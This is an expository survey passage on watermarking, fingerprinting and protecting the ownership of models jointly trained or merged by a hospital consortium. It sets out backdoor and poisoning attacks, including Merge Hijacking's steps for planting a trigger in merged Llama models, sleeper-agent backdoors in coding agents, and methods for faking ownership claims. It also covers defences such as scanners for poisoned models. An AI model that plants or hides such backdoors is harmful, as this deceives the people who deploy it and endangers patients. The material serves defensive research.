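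The durability of marks in the parameters is harder to judge. Li and colleagues could still read their marks after 50 more training passes. But *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such marks as easy to remove and cites earlier work that removed them by shifting weights, retraining the model or adapting it to a new task.

Some watermarks are designed to survive distillation. Liu and colleagues describe EWE, which ties its triggers to features that the model also needs for ordinary inputs, and DAWN, which has an online service answer a small share of queries wrongly so that a distilled model learns the errors. DAWN would be a bad choice for the ten hospitals because a cancer detector should not give deliberately wrong answers to real queries, and a member that holds the parameters can bypass the service by querying its own copy.

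### What an insider can do

A buyer usually gets one finished copy of the model, while a participating hospital has every version it received, real scans to retrain on, and probably a description of the marking method. Cheng and colleagues assume that dishonest participants may store intermediate models and directly alter the parameters connected with the mark. Tests of *BlackCATT* showed that an early version can be almost as good as the finished model and much harder to trace.

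Insiders can also locate a watermark by comparing their copies of the model. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which all participants' copies are identical except in a small region that holds the recipient's mark. If two hospitals subtract one copy from the other, every parameter outside that region gives zero, so they can find the region and retrain or scramble only the parameters inside it. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests giving each participant a personalised model, so that the copies differ everywhere. Subtraction does not reveal a mark that is the same in every copy.

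The aggregator's operator is in the strongest position to defeat an ownership proof, because it may also see the participants' individual models. Gu and colleagues propose a scheme that recovers a logo using statistics from a participant's own training. They assume that the attacker has no direct access to any participant's local model, but in plain federated learning the aggregator receives these models. The assumption is therefore safe only if participants keep the statistics to themselves or a protocol hides the individual models.

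An operator can remove marks during training. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) tested this with marked training text in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*. A participant generates the text with a language model that slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on this text picks up the preference, and the participant can later test for it by querying the model. In the experiment, two of 30 participants used marked text. When the server averaged all updates, the test on a 600-million-parameter Qwen model gave a false-match probability below one in $10^{59}$. When the server used RandEigen, a robust rule that repeatedly discards outlying updates, the probability was 0.39, which is no evidence of marking. Two other robust rules weakened the marks but left them detectable.

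Their remedy, CamoMark, leaves the marked text unchanged but adjusts the numbers that represent its words inside the model until the update resembles one from ordinary text. When marked text made up 3.3% of the data, this lowered the false-match probability to 0.018. The paper counts anything below 0.05 as detection, but that is too lenient for an accusation. An owner who tested 50 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.018 would have a 60% chance of at least one false match. With 13.3% marked data, the probability was about five in $10^{11}$, which would be convincing.

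Huang and colleagues report that the mark also survived later fine-tuning, pruning and distillation in most settings. Their distillation test was fairly easy, though, because the new model started from the marked model's parameters. CamoMark also creates a problem for the consortium, because a participant that can get a watermark past RandEigen by making its update look ordinary could probably get a backdoor past it in the same way, much as CHAMP did with Krum.

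### Claiming a model that nobody copied

Most research on ownership tests assumes that the accused is dishonest. Liu and colleagues looked at dishonest accusers instead. They first described a general test that covers most watermarks and fingerprints. The accuser submits a set of inputs $x_i$ with chosen answers $y_i$, together with a dated commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a claim without revealing them. A judge then makes four checks:

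1. The accuser's own model gives enough of the chosen answers.
2. The suspect model also gives enough of them.
3. The commitment matches the accuser's model, inputs and answers.
4. The commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

For many watermarks, the chosen answers must also be wrong, because any good model would give the right ones. The judge computes the match rate of a model $F$ on $n$ inputs as

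$$\text{match}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } y_i \text{ is wrong}\big]$$

and accepts the claim if it exceeds a threshold $T$.

The test relies on the idea that only a copy would make the same unusual mistakes. Adversarial examples undermine this. They are inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly, and an example made for one model often fools others trained for the same task, probably because the models have learned similar features. A dishonest accuser trains a model $F_A$ and $m$ helper models on similar data, then alters a picture $x$ with true label $y$ over 100 steps:

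$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\Big[L(F_A(x), y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F_j(x), y)\Big]\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the models' combined error $L$, and the clip keeps the changes small. The accuser then registers the altered pictures. When someone else later trains a model for the same task, that model will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the accuser's commitment will be older.

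Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 pictures of objects against a model with a different architecture, trained on different data. A judge can set the threshold $T$ from how well unrelated models match, from how well stolen copies match, or halfway between the two. The table gives the halfway and the strictest thresholds.

| Method imitated | Halfway threshold | Strictest threshold | Innocent model's match rate |
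|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers with random wrong labels | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Triggers that look like ordinary pictures | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Fingerprint from adversarial examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

The false claim passed every halfway threshold and three of the five strictest ones. The paper's text lists only the ordinary-looking triggers as an exception at the strictest level, but by its own figures the claim also failed against DAWN in this setting. If an unrelated model guessed among ten classes, 94 matches out of 100 would be practically impossible. The binomial formula assumes the accuser did not choose inputs that unrelated models get wrong, so it gives no protection here.

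The attack also worked on a commercial product, Amazon's Rekognition service, which matched about 68% of the chosen answers about faces. That was enough to pass the strictest threshold for all five methods. The attack needed little computing time. For the pictures of objects, training ten helper models took about three hours on one graphics processor, and altering the pictures took 14 minutes. The accuser's model could also be worse than the victim's, since one with 75% accuracy was enough to pass the halfway thresholds against a model with 86%.

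The accuser needs data similar to the victim's, and Liu and colleagues accept that this may protect models trained on rare or private data. An outside company might therefore struggle to make a false claim against the ten hospitals. But a member hospital has suitable scans and could falsely accuse a company that had trained its own detector honestly.

Fingerprints that compare two models' outputs have a related weakness. Shao and colleagues altered pictures so that every good model classified them correctly with high confidence, which made the models' outputs look alike. On pictures of dogs, the average distance ModelDiff measured between the accuser's model and unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

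Liu and colleagues' general test does not cover parameter marks, but a carelessly designed mark allows a similar trick. The scale parameters in normalisation layers usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so an accuser who chose only positive secret weights and a mark of all ones would probably find that mark in almost any network. The secret weights should therefore come from a random source that the accuser cannot control.

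### Making false claims harder

A dated commitment stops an accuser from inventing evidence after seeing the suspect model. Without one, the accuser could query that model and build inputs that fool only it. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp, so owners of today's models lack this protection. But the attack Liu and colleagues describe works despite commitments, because the accuser prepares its evidence in advance.

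The judge could train several unrelated models and reject any evidence that incriminates them too. An accuser might copy these models by querying them through repeated disputes, then craft evidence that does not incriminate them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. It would be safer for the judge to choose the triggers itself. With fingerprints, the judge can wait until there is a dispute to do this, but with watermarks, each owner would have to contact the judge before training, even if no dispute ever arose. Ten hospitals could manage this, but it would be a burden for thousands of phones.

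Potential victims can also train their models on adversarial examples with the correct labels, so that the models resist them. This lowered an innocent model's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the halfway threshold for triggers with random labels. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

Digital signatures can stop a different kind of fraud, in which hospital B presents hospital A's credentials as its own. In *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Luo and Chow (2024) describe FedSOV as adding unforgeable signatures to FedIPR so that many participants can verify their ownership credentials. A signature alone cannot show that A's triggers would fail on an unrelated model, so A could still sign a set of adversarial examples.

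FIT-Print makes the evidence harder to fake by requiring the suspect's outputs to spell out a chosen picture, such as a logo of 256 black and white squares. In one version, the owner adds a small change $r_i$ to each test picture $x_i$ and reads one bit from how much the model's output $M$ changes:

$$b_i = \text{sign}\big(\cos(M(x_i + r_i), M(x_i)) - \cos\alpha\big)$$

The angle $\alpha$ sets how different the two outputs must be to count as −1 instead of +1. The owner adjusts the changes until the bits form the logo on its own model and on altered copies, then registers the model, pictures and logo with a date. A suspect model matches if at most 31.6% of its bits are wrong, which would happen by chance about once in a billion attempts. When a thief tried to overwrite the fingerprint, the share of wrong bits rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%. The share reached 14.9% when a thief who knew the logo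 trained the model to avoid it.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser by including unrelated models when they adjusted the pictures. The unrelated models they tested still had too many wrong bits to match. This is encouraging, but the one-in-a-billion figure applies to random pictures, not to pictures an accuser has optimised, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. The margin also shrinks when a service reveals only its top answer. Copies then averaged 22.7% wrong bits and unrelated models 36.9%, against a limit of 31.6%.

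### Two co-owners who both pass

Suppose hospitals A and B each claim to be the sole owner of a detector that B sold to a company. A registered a 64-bit mark on 1 March, the ten hospitals trained the model from 10 March to 30 April, and B registered its mark on 5 May. The threshold is 52 correct bits. The judge examines the company's copy and two others.

| Model | A's bits correct | B's bits correct |
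|---|---|---|
| Shared model from the middle of training | 61 | 31 |
| Hospital C's final copy | 63 | 34 |
| The company's copy | 62 | 64 |

Both marks pass verification on the company's copy. In the other two models, only about half the bits in B's mark match, as expected by chance, so B must have added it to its own copy after training. The dates also show that B's mark came later. FIT-Print rejects the later of two otherwise valid fingerprints, and *EmbTracker* proposes that a trusted authority identify whoever registered first as the original owner.

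But A's earlier mark doesn't make A the sole owner. B also trained the model and still has whatever rights the agreement gives it. If A and B had both registered before training, five minutes apart, every copy would contain both marks, but the date rule would unfairly reject B's. The rule is even less fair for fingerprints, because every member holds the finished model and can make a valid fingerprint of it, so the first to register would win.

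The hospitals could avoid this by registering all ten marks in one signed entry before the first round and agreeing that the marks rank equally. Dates would then matter only against claimants who are not in that entry. Several members should also keep dated copies of the shared model from different rounds, because the judge could not have detected B's late mark from the company's copy alone. Marks cannot show whether B had the right to sell the model, which depends on the agreement.

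### A harmful backdoor under the name of a watermark

A trigger-set watermark is a backdoor, so a hospital could register a harmful trigger as its watermark, such as a small mark that makes the detector output "healthy". The trigger would prove that the hospital took part, but anyone who knew about it could use it to hide a tumour. Rules that filter out unusual updates may block such triggers, but they can also erase legitimate watermarks, as RandEigen did.

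Luo and Chow's system, Sanitizer, tries to keep the marks and remove the danger. It runs on the server and treats every trigger as potentially harmful:

1. In each round, the server makes each participant's model forget the ordinary task and notes which parts change most. These parts tend to carry the backdoor.
2. It searches them for a small pattern $\Delta$, at a position $m$, that makes the model give some answer $y_t$ to any picture $x$:

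$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

3. It sets the suspicious parts to zero before averaging.
4. After the last round, it retrains the final model so that each pattern works only on an artificial background assigned to that participant, such as a plain colour.

The penalty $\lambda|m|$ in step 2 favours small patterns. Spreading the search over all rounds and limiting it to part of each model reduced the server's time per round from 143 to 28 seconds.

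The main tests had 20 participants, half of them with harmful backdoors. On pictures of objects, 98.9% of honest marks and 97.0% of harmful backdoors worked without Sanitizer. With it, honest marks worked 99.95% of the time on their artificial backgrounds, while harmful triggers on natural pictures worked 12.2% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. Accuracy was 87.2% with Sanitizer, 88.1% without it and 92.1% for a model with no backdoors. Sanitizer also helped when pairs of participants used the same trigger with different answers, raising the share of honest marks that worked from 62.3% to 99.8%.

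The results depend on a trusted server that can inspect individual models and has some clean data (5% of the dataset in the tests). The server learns every participant's trigger and assigns the final backgrounds, so a dishonest operator could prove ownership in anyone's name. If it assigns the backgrounds only after training, the hospitals' earlier commitments don't cover the marks they will use. Assigning and registering the backgrounds in advance would fix this second problem.

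Luo and Chow tested patches, a blended image and an optimised pattern as triggers, and say Sanitizer is not a general defence against backdoors. It may miss a backdoor that responds to a natural feature, such as the green cars in earlier attacks, because there is no small pattern to find. Differences between participants' data also weakened it. In the most uneven setting, harmful triggers worked 17.9% of the time and accuracy fell to 77.2%. Harmless marks may also be easier to evade. A company could programme its detector to reject any image that doesn't look like a scan. This would be sensible medical practice, but it would also block every trigger on a plain background.

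### Conflicts with robustness and privacy

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to see whether ownership evidence survives two other common protections. One was adversarial training, here meaning training on adversarial examples with the correct labels. (Hayes and Ohrimenko used the term for two networks that train against each other.) The other was differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. Take two datasets, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that are identical except for a single record. Whatever group $S$ of possible models one picks, a private training method $A$ must be almost equally likely to produce a model in $S$ from either dataset:

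$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

In differential privacy, a small $\varepsilon$ gives strong protection, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. The usual method caps each example's effect on a training step and adds random noise. Triggers are a few odd examples that the model has to memorise, and this method prevents that memorisation.

The study combined each protection with three kinds of ownership evidence. The first was a set of 100 triggers. The second was "radioactive" data, training pictures with tiny changes that help their owner recognise models trained on them. Such a model makes a smaller error on the changed pictures than on the originals, and a difference below 0.01 counts as a failure. The third was dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that tests whether a model responds differently to the owner's training records than to other data.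 The table shows the results for pictures of objects.

| Evidence | Alone | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers that worked | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| Error difference for radioactive data | 0.202 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| False-match probability of dataset inference | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ |

Differential privacy reduced the triggers' success rate to roughly chance level, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 38%, leaving it not worth stealing. On two simpler datasets, accuracy stayed at 86% and 97%, and 30% and 36% of the triggers still worked. Szyller and Asokan count these as failures because the success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. However, by the binomial formula, an unrelated model whose answers are independent would match 30 of 100 triggers with ten possible answers only about once in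 40 million attempts, so the marks, though much weaker, could still have supported an ownership claim.

Adversarial training left the triggers intact, but the triggers lowered the model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 82% to 65%. Radioactive data failed completely, probably because its tiny changes resemble the ones that adversarial training trains a model to ignore. A hospital that uses adversarial training to guard against false claims could therefore not trace its data this way.

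Szyller and Asokan tried training the marks separately, without the other protection. Under differential privacy, this restored the triggers to 97% and 99% on the simpler datasets and to 67% on pictures of objects. It is a reasonable compromise if the triggers contain no patient data, although the formal privacy guarantee may no longer cover the whole model. Separate training did little to resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

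Dataset inference was the only method that conflicted with neither protection, but it can lead to false accusations. Szyller and Asokan found that it flagged models trained independently on similar data, even when the datasets had no records in common. In Liu and colleagues' tests on pictures of objects, the highest-scoring independent model scored 90% on the test's scale, while the lowest-scoring real copy scored only 73%. A company that had trained its own detector on similar scans could easily fail such a test, so the hospitals should not rely on it to accuse anyone.

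## What changes when owners contribute finished models?

Instead of training in joint rounds, the ten hospitals could each contribute a finished model, and all ten could be merged in one step. This takes far less coordination, but no hospital sees how the others' models were made. The contributors may not know one another, since people often merge models that strangers have published on sites such as Hugging Face.

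### Adding up differences from a common base

Most merging methods need models that their owners fine-tuned from the same public base model. If the base has parameters $\theta_0$ and hospital $i$'s model has parameters $\theta_i$, researchers call the difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ a task vector. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

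Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model. Hospital A fine-tunes its copy to find lung tumours and ends at 0.60, and hospital B fine-tunes its copy to find fractures and ends at 0.44. The differences from the base are +0.10 and −0.06, so merging them with a weight of 0.5 each gives 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.52. Some methods first drop differences that are small or have opposite signs.

Merging works because fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Two models fine-tuned from the same base stay in the same region of low error as that base, and a model halfway between them usually has a low error too.

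### Backdoors that survive the merge

In federated learning, a backdoor tends to fade as honest participants keep training. Merging happens only once, so no later rounds wear the backdoor away, but the merge itself dilutes it. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, describe a backdoor as a difference between two models trained for the same task, one with the backdoor and one without:

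$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

If one of ten models contains $v$ and each has a weight of 0.1, the merged model contains $0.1v$. The attacker therefore needs a backdoor that still works at a tenth of its strength.

They tested this by merging ten image classifiers, one of them backdoored. All ten came from the same base model, CLIP, and had learned the same task. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the picture. The table shows how often the trigger worked after merging, on two datasets with 100 classes each.

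| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed patch, strengthened backdoor | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Optimised patch (BadMerging) | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Optimised patch, strengthened backdoor | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of a clean merge, so it would not have given the attacker away.

BadMerging is a 2024 attack on merged image models. The attacker first searches for a patch that already confuses the public base model, then trains their own model on blends of clean and poisoned features, which imitate the effect of merging.

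To strengthen a backdoor, Pawlak and colleagues subtract each of several clean models from the backdoored one. They keep only the parameters whose difference has the same sign every time and add up those differences. The choice of parameters matters, because an equally large random selection raised BadMerging's success on CIFAR-100 only to 36%.

An optimised patch survives merging because it exploits a weakness of the base model, which all ten models share. Such patches stayed effective even when all ten merged models were clean. Rejecting a suspicious contribution would therefore not be enough, and the hospitals should also test the base model before they agree to use it.

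Pawlak and colleagues also tried a defence in which they trained a harmless backdoor, triggered by a white square, and subtracted its vector from the merged model. They reasoned that different backdoors resemble one another. On ImageNet-100 this lowered BadMerging's success from 84% to 67%, but the strengthened version of the attack still worked 99.8% of the time. The abstract therefore overstates the defence when it describes it as effective against unknown threats.

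Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, designed an attack for language models. BadMerging failed on these even before merging. An ordinary backdoor worked every time before merging and never afterwards. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It fine-tunes the base model on four small public datasets, once with poisoned examples and once without, and takes the difference as the backdoor vector.
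2. It drops part of this vector at random, keeping large values more often than small ones, and enlarges what remains to make up for the loss.
3. It doubles the result and adds it to the base model.
4. It fine-tunes this altered base on the task that it will advertise, so that the published model is useful.

The attacker doesn't need to know which other models the victim will merge or by which method. In the main test, the victim merged three versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One judged whether two sentences meant the same, one whether a sentence answered a question, and one whether a tweet was hateful. The attacker wanted the merged model to answer "merging" whenever the input contained the rare word "MG". Across four merging methods, this worked on 92% to 100% of such inputs in all three tasks, although the attacker had trained for only one of the tasks. Accuracy on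 ordinary inputs fell by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The doubling in step 3 offsets the dilution, much like the scaled-up updates in federated learning, and it has a similar limit. When the attacker tripled the vector, accuracy on the question task fell from 84.6% to 69.8%. A victim can weaken the attack by giving the malicious model very little weight, but the merged model then learns little from it. The attack still had a high success rate at a weight of 0.2 out of 1.

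Defences applied after the merge helped only partly. Having another language model rephrase every input lowered the attack's success rate to about 40%. Replacing suspicious words in the answers stopped attacks that forced a fixed answer, but it cut accuracy on the tweets from 85% to 57% and still let through about 70% of attacks that flipped the correct answer. Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples and then pruning it had no effect. Robust averaging rules are unlikely to help when each model does a different job, because there is no majority of similar contributions to compare each one with.

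Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that models that are safe on their own can merge into an unsafe one. The hospitals would therefore have to test the merged model as well as each contribution.

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent than in a model that only answers questions. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Planting such a backdoor may not require any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant one in a capable agent. It also reports that leading AI agents can spot such edits when they examine the parameters.

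Other detection methods look for traces of poisoned training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that testing alone is unreliable because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the company's scanner doesn't need to know the trigger. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and on unusual patterns in how they process text. It might miss a backdoor that somebody edited in directly, because such a model has no poisoned examples to memorise.

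### Merging without permission

Suppose one hospital publishes its tumour detector for research use only. A company downloads it, merges it with its own model and sells the result. The company gets the hospital's expertise almost for free, and blending the parameters makes the detector's origin hard to recognise. The hospital can try to prove the merge afterwards using a mark in its model, or alter its parameters before publication so that merging fails.

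Merging can easily destroy a mark stored in the parameters. Suppose the sign of a secret weighted sum of the parameters stores one bit, and the hospital has trained that sum from +0.30 in the base model to −0.10. If the company merges the hospital's model with a weight of 0.5, the sum becomes 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.40) = +0.10, and the bit is wrong. The hospital could instead read the bit from the difference between the merged model's sum and the base model's, which is −0.20. Scaling by a positive weight never changes the sign of this difference, although the other merged models might.

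Pawlak and colleagues point out that a backdoor that survives merging could serve as a watermark. An optimised patch would be a poor choice because it also works on models that never contained the owner's parameters, so it would lead to false claims against anyone who used the same base model. Fixed patches are safer because they had no effect on clean models. The strengthened fixed patch worked only 12% to 29% of the time after a ten-way merge, but that is still well above the roughly 1% of the time that an unrelated model with 100 classes should give the chosen answer.

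### Parameters that resist merging

Many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same answers. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters, 2 and 3, to get 6. If the owner changes them to 20 and 0.3, the product is still 6 and the model works as before. Another model from the same base has parameters 2.2 and 2.8, with a product of 6.16. Averaging its parameters with the original ones gives 2.1 × 2.9 = 6.09, which is close to both models' products, but averaging them with the altered ones gives 11.1 × 1.55 = 17.2, which is far from both.

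PaRaMS (2025) was the first method to use this idea against merging. It reorders the units in some layers and rescales parts of the attention layers, which determine how strongly each part of an input affects the others. MergeLock, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, alters the attention layers more thoroughly. These layers turn the input $X$ into "queries" $XW_Q$ and "keys" $XW_K$ and multiply the two. The owner draws a random matrix $A$ that has an inverse, replaces $W_Q$ with $W_Q A$ and $W_K$ with $W_K A^{-\top}$, and the product stays the same:

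$$(XW_QA)(XW_KA^{-\top})^\top = XW_Q\,A A^{-1}\,W_K^\top X^\top = (XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top$$

The owner does the same with a second pair of matrices. Anyone who knows the random matrices can restore the original parameters, so the owner can give these matrices to permitted users as a key.

An attacker without the key can try to realign the protected model with another one before merging them. Wang and colleagues found that this undid PaRaMS almost completely, because an attacker can work out the reordering and reverse it. MergeLock resisted much better, but the realignment in their main tests could only rotate the parameters, and MergeLock also stretches them. In the toy example, an attacker who knows that the base model has values near 2 and 3 can see that 20 is about ten times too large and correct both numbers. Fine-tuning had also barely changed the real attention parameters, so an attacker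 could probably estimate $A$ by finding the matrix that best turns the base model's $W_Q$ into the protected $W_Q$.

MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, changes what the model has learned as well as how it stores it. The owner first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large parameters, which spreads the learned skill over many small ones. This gives parameters $\theta'$. The owner then subtracts part of the task vector:

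$$\hat{\theta} = \theta' - \beta\, M \odot (\theta' - \theta_0)$$

$M$ is 1 for selected important parameters outside the most critical layers and 0 for all others. The tests used $\beta = 1$, which resets the selected parameters to their base-model values.

Chen and colleagues report that MergeGuard lowers the accuracy of merged models by up to 90%, with less than 1.5% loss for the protected model. Their table shows larger losses for the protected model on three of eight image tasks: 2.0 percentage points for textures, 4.1 for car models and 4.4 for satellite pictures. The protection is also uneven. On traffic signs, accuracy after the simplest form of task arithmetic fell from 87% to 13%, but on pictures of scenes, accuracy after another merging method fell only from 77% to 71%. Averaged over the eight tasks, models merged by task arithmetic scored 40% with MergeGuard and 84% without it.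 The public base model scored 65%, so a company would usually have done better not to merge a protected model.

MergeGuard was also tested against two attacks by mergers who know about it. Subtracting a scaled copy of the protected model from the merged one raised the average to 65%, only the level of the free base model. Retraining while avoiding the estimated direction of the disturbance gave an average of 52%.

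These methods assume that the owner releases a whole model. Many owners release only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters $\Delta$ that users add to a base model they already have. MergeLock cannot work on an adapter alone, because its changes cancel only if the owner also changes the base. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that MergeLock cut the average accuracy of adapters from 88% to about 5% before any merging. PaRaMS left the adapters usable but did not hinder merging.

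Jang and colleagues' own method, TRAP², covers both adapters and whole models. It uses the fact that merging usually rescales each contribution, for instance to a tenth in an equal merge of ten. During fine-tuning, the owner minimises

$$J(\Delta) = L(\theta_0 + \Delta) - c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{s}\,L(\theta_0 + s\Delta)\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $c$ sets the strength of the protection and $s$ is a random scale that is never close to 1. The first term makes the adapter work at full strength. The second rewards it for failing at any other strength.

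Used alone, protected adapters performed as well as ordinary ones, at 88%. When one of eight merged adapters was protected, the merged model did worse than the untouched base in all 13 combinations of merging methods and settings, even though the party merging them could search for the best scale. Ordinary merges reached only 48% to 55% in this test, compared with 42% for the base, so merging offered little improvement even without protection. On two other image models, merges with a protected adapter also did worse than the base in every case.

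The table puts the results together. The tests used different models and tasks, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Test | Merged without protection | Merged with protection | After attempts to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Pairs of image models | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| MergeLock | Pairs of image models | 85% | 6% | 11% |
| MergeGuard | Larger image models | 84% | 40% | 52% to 65% |
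| TRAP² | Eight adapters | 48% | 23% | 45% to 49% |

Results evidently depend heavily on the set-up. With PaRaMS, merged models averaged 10% in Wang and colleagues' tests but 63% in Chen and colleagues' tests on a larger model. The attempts to undo TRAP² used data from the tasks, unlike those against PaRaMS and MergeLock, and brought the merged model a few points above the base.

Someone determined to combine the models can get around all four methods. Each method leaves the protected model's answers intact, or nearly so, because legitimate users need them. The company could therefore distil the protected model, or keep both models whole and send each question to the right one. Neither approach triggers the protection, because neither adds the models' parameters together. Chen and colleagues exclude distillation by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources for it. This is reasonable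 for people who merge models to save resources, but not for a company that wants to sell a cancer detector.

Protection against merging is also awkward inside a consortium, because members want to merge their models with one another. MergeLock's key would let them do so, but any member could pass the key on with the model. Jang and colleagues leave authorized merging outside the scope of TRAP².

### Separate experts under one router

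*FlexOlmo* also keeps the contributions separate and sends each input to the right ones, but with the owners' consent. Its language model has many layers, and in each one the router selects from several experts.

All owners start from the same public model, which in the tests had seven billion parameters. Each owner makes a second copy of the model's feedforward parts, which process each token separately, and trains only this copy on its private data. The original feedforward parts stay in place next to the copy, and both they and the attention layers are frozen. The copy, called an expert, therefore learns to work alongside the public one. Because every owner does this, the experts also work together when they are combined later, even though they were never trained together. In a small test with four experts, the combined model scored 46.7 on average when the owners trained this way and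 38.8 when they trained without the frozen public expert.

The router normally needs joint training too. Here, each owner supplies its own part of the router, a list of numbers $r_i$ that summarises its data. The owner starts with the average of many documents, as an existing program represents them, and refines it while training the expert. To combine the experts, someone stacks these lists. For each token $x$, the router computes a score $r_i \cdot x$ for every expert and runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

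$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\, M_i(x)$$

$M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and its weight $p_i$ rises with its score. Suppose the scores for a token from a radiology report are 2.0 for hospital A's expert, 1.2 for the public one and 0.5 for hospital B's. With $k = 2$, the model combines the outputs of the two highest-scoring experts, A's and the public one, and gives A's more weight. Each owner has compared its expert only with the public one, so the designers subtract a little from every private expert's score to keep it from being selected too easily.

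The full test imitated seven private collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion at a time. In the paper's main results, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, a relative gain of about 24%, although the paper reports 41%. Most of the improvement came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8 to 49, and code, where it rose from 1 to 17. On a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 56 to 60.

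In the test with four experts, *FlexOlmo* scored 47.8, about four points below the 51.5 of a comparable model trained on all the data together. But the pooled model used twice as much computing, and with the same amount as *FlexOlmo* it scored only 46.3.

This design makes it much clearer to the hospitals who made what, because each expert has one maker. Each expert is also easy to steal, since every partner with the combined model has it as a separate piece. A dishonest owner could probably plant a backdoor in its expert and enlarge its own $r_i$ so that the router picks that expert more often. If the others found out, they could at least remove the expert and the backdoor with it.

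### Can partners extract the private data?

An expert may reveal some of its training text. *FlexOlmo* measured this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. It gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
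| Public model, which had not seen the collection | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |
| Combined model with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The team considers these rates an upper limit for its collections, because the mathematics dataset was the smallest and the expert was trained on it three times. The attacker also needs the beginning of each document. But a partner that holds the parameters could isolate one expert instead of querying the combined model, so the 1.6% may be the more relevant figure.

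A rate of 0.7% means 70 documents in 10,000. A publisher might accept this, but a hospital could hardly accept it for patient records. The team recommends that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which each owner can decide for itself. The hospitals would then have to check whether their watermarks still work, since differential privacy can prevent a model from memorising triggers.

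### Withdrawing a contribution

The consortium's agreement may give a hospital the right to leave. With *FlexOlmo*, the others only have to delete its expert and its $r_i$. When *FlexOlmo* removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. The departing hospital can keep using its expert with the public model.

No other expert ever learned from that hospital's data, so the removal is complete unless the owners also tuned the whole router after combining the experts. They do this tuning on public documents that resemble each private collection, which they find with a classifier trained on the private data. The tuned router then depends slightly on every collection, so a strict removal requires tuning it again without the departing hospital. The hospitals could also skip the tuning, which raised the average score only from 51.3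 to 52.4.

Federated averaging is less simple, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose hospitals A and B train one parameter, starting at 0.50. The value that fits best is 0.90 for A's data and 0.70 for B's, and in each round a hospital moves the parameter halfway to its own best value.

| | A's update | B's update | New shared value | Value if B had trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
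| Round 1 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Round 2 | +0.125 | +0.025 | 0.725 | 0.65 |

If A leaves and the aggregator keeps only B's recorded updates, the parameter ends at 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.625 instead of 0.65. B's second update was small because A had already pushed the parameter up, so A still affects the result. In a real model, such errors build up over hundreds of rounds and millions of parameters.

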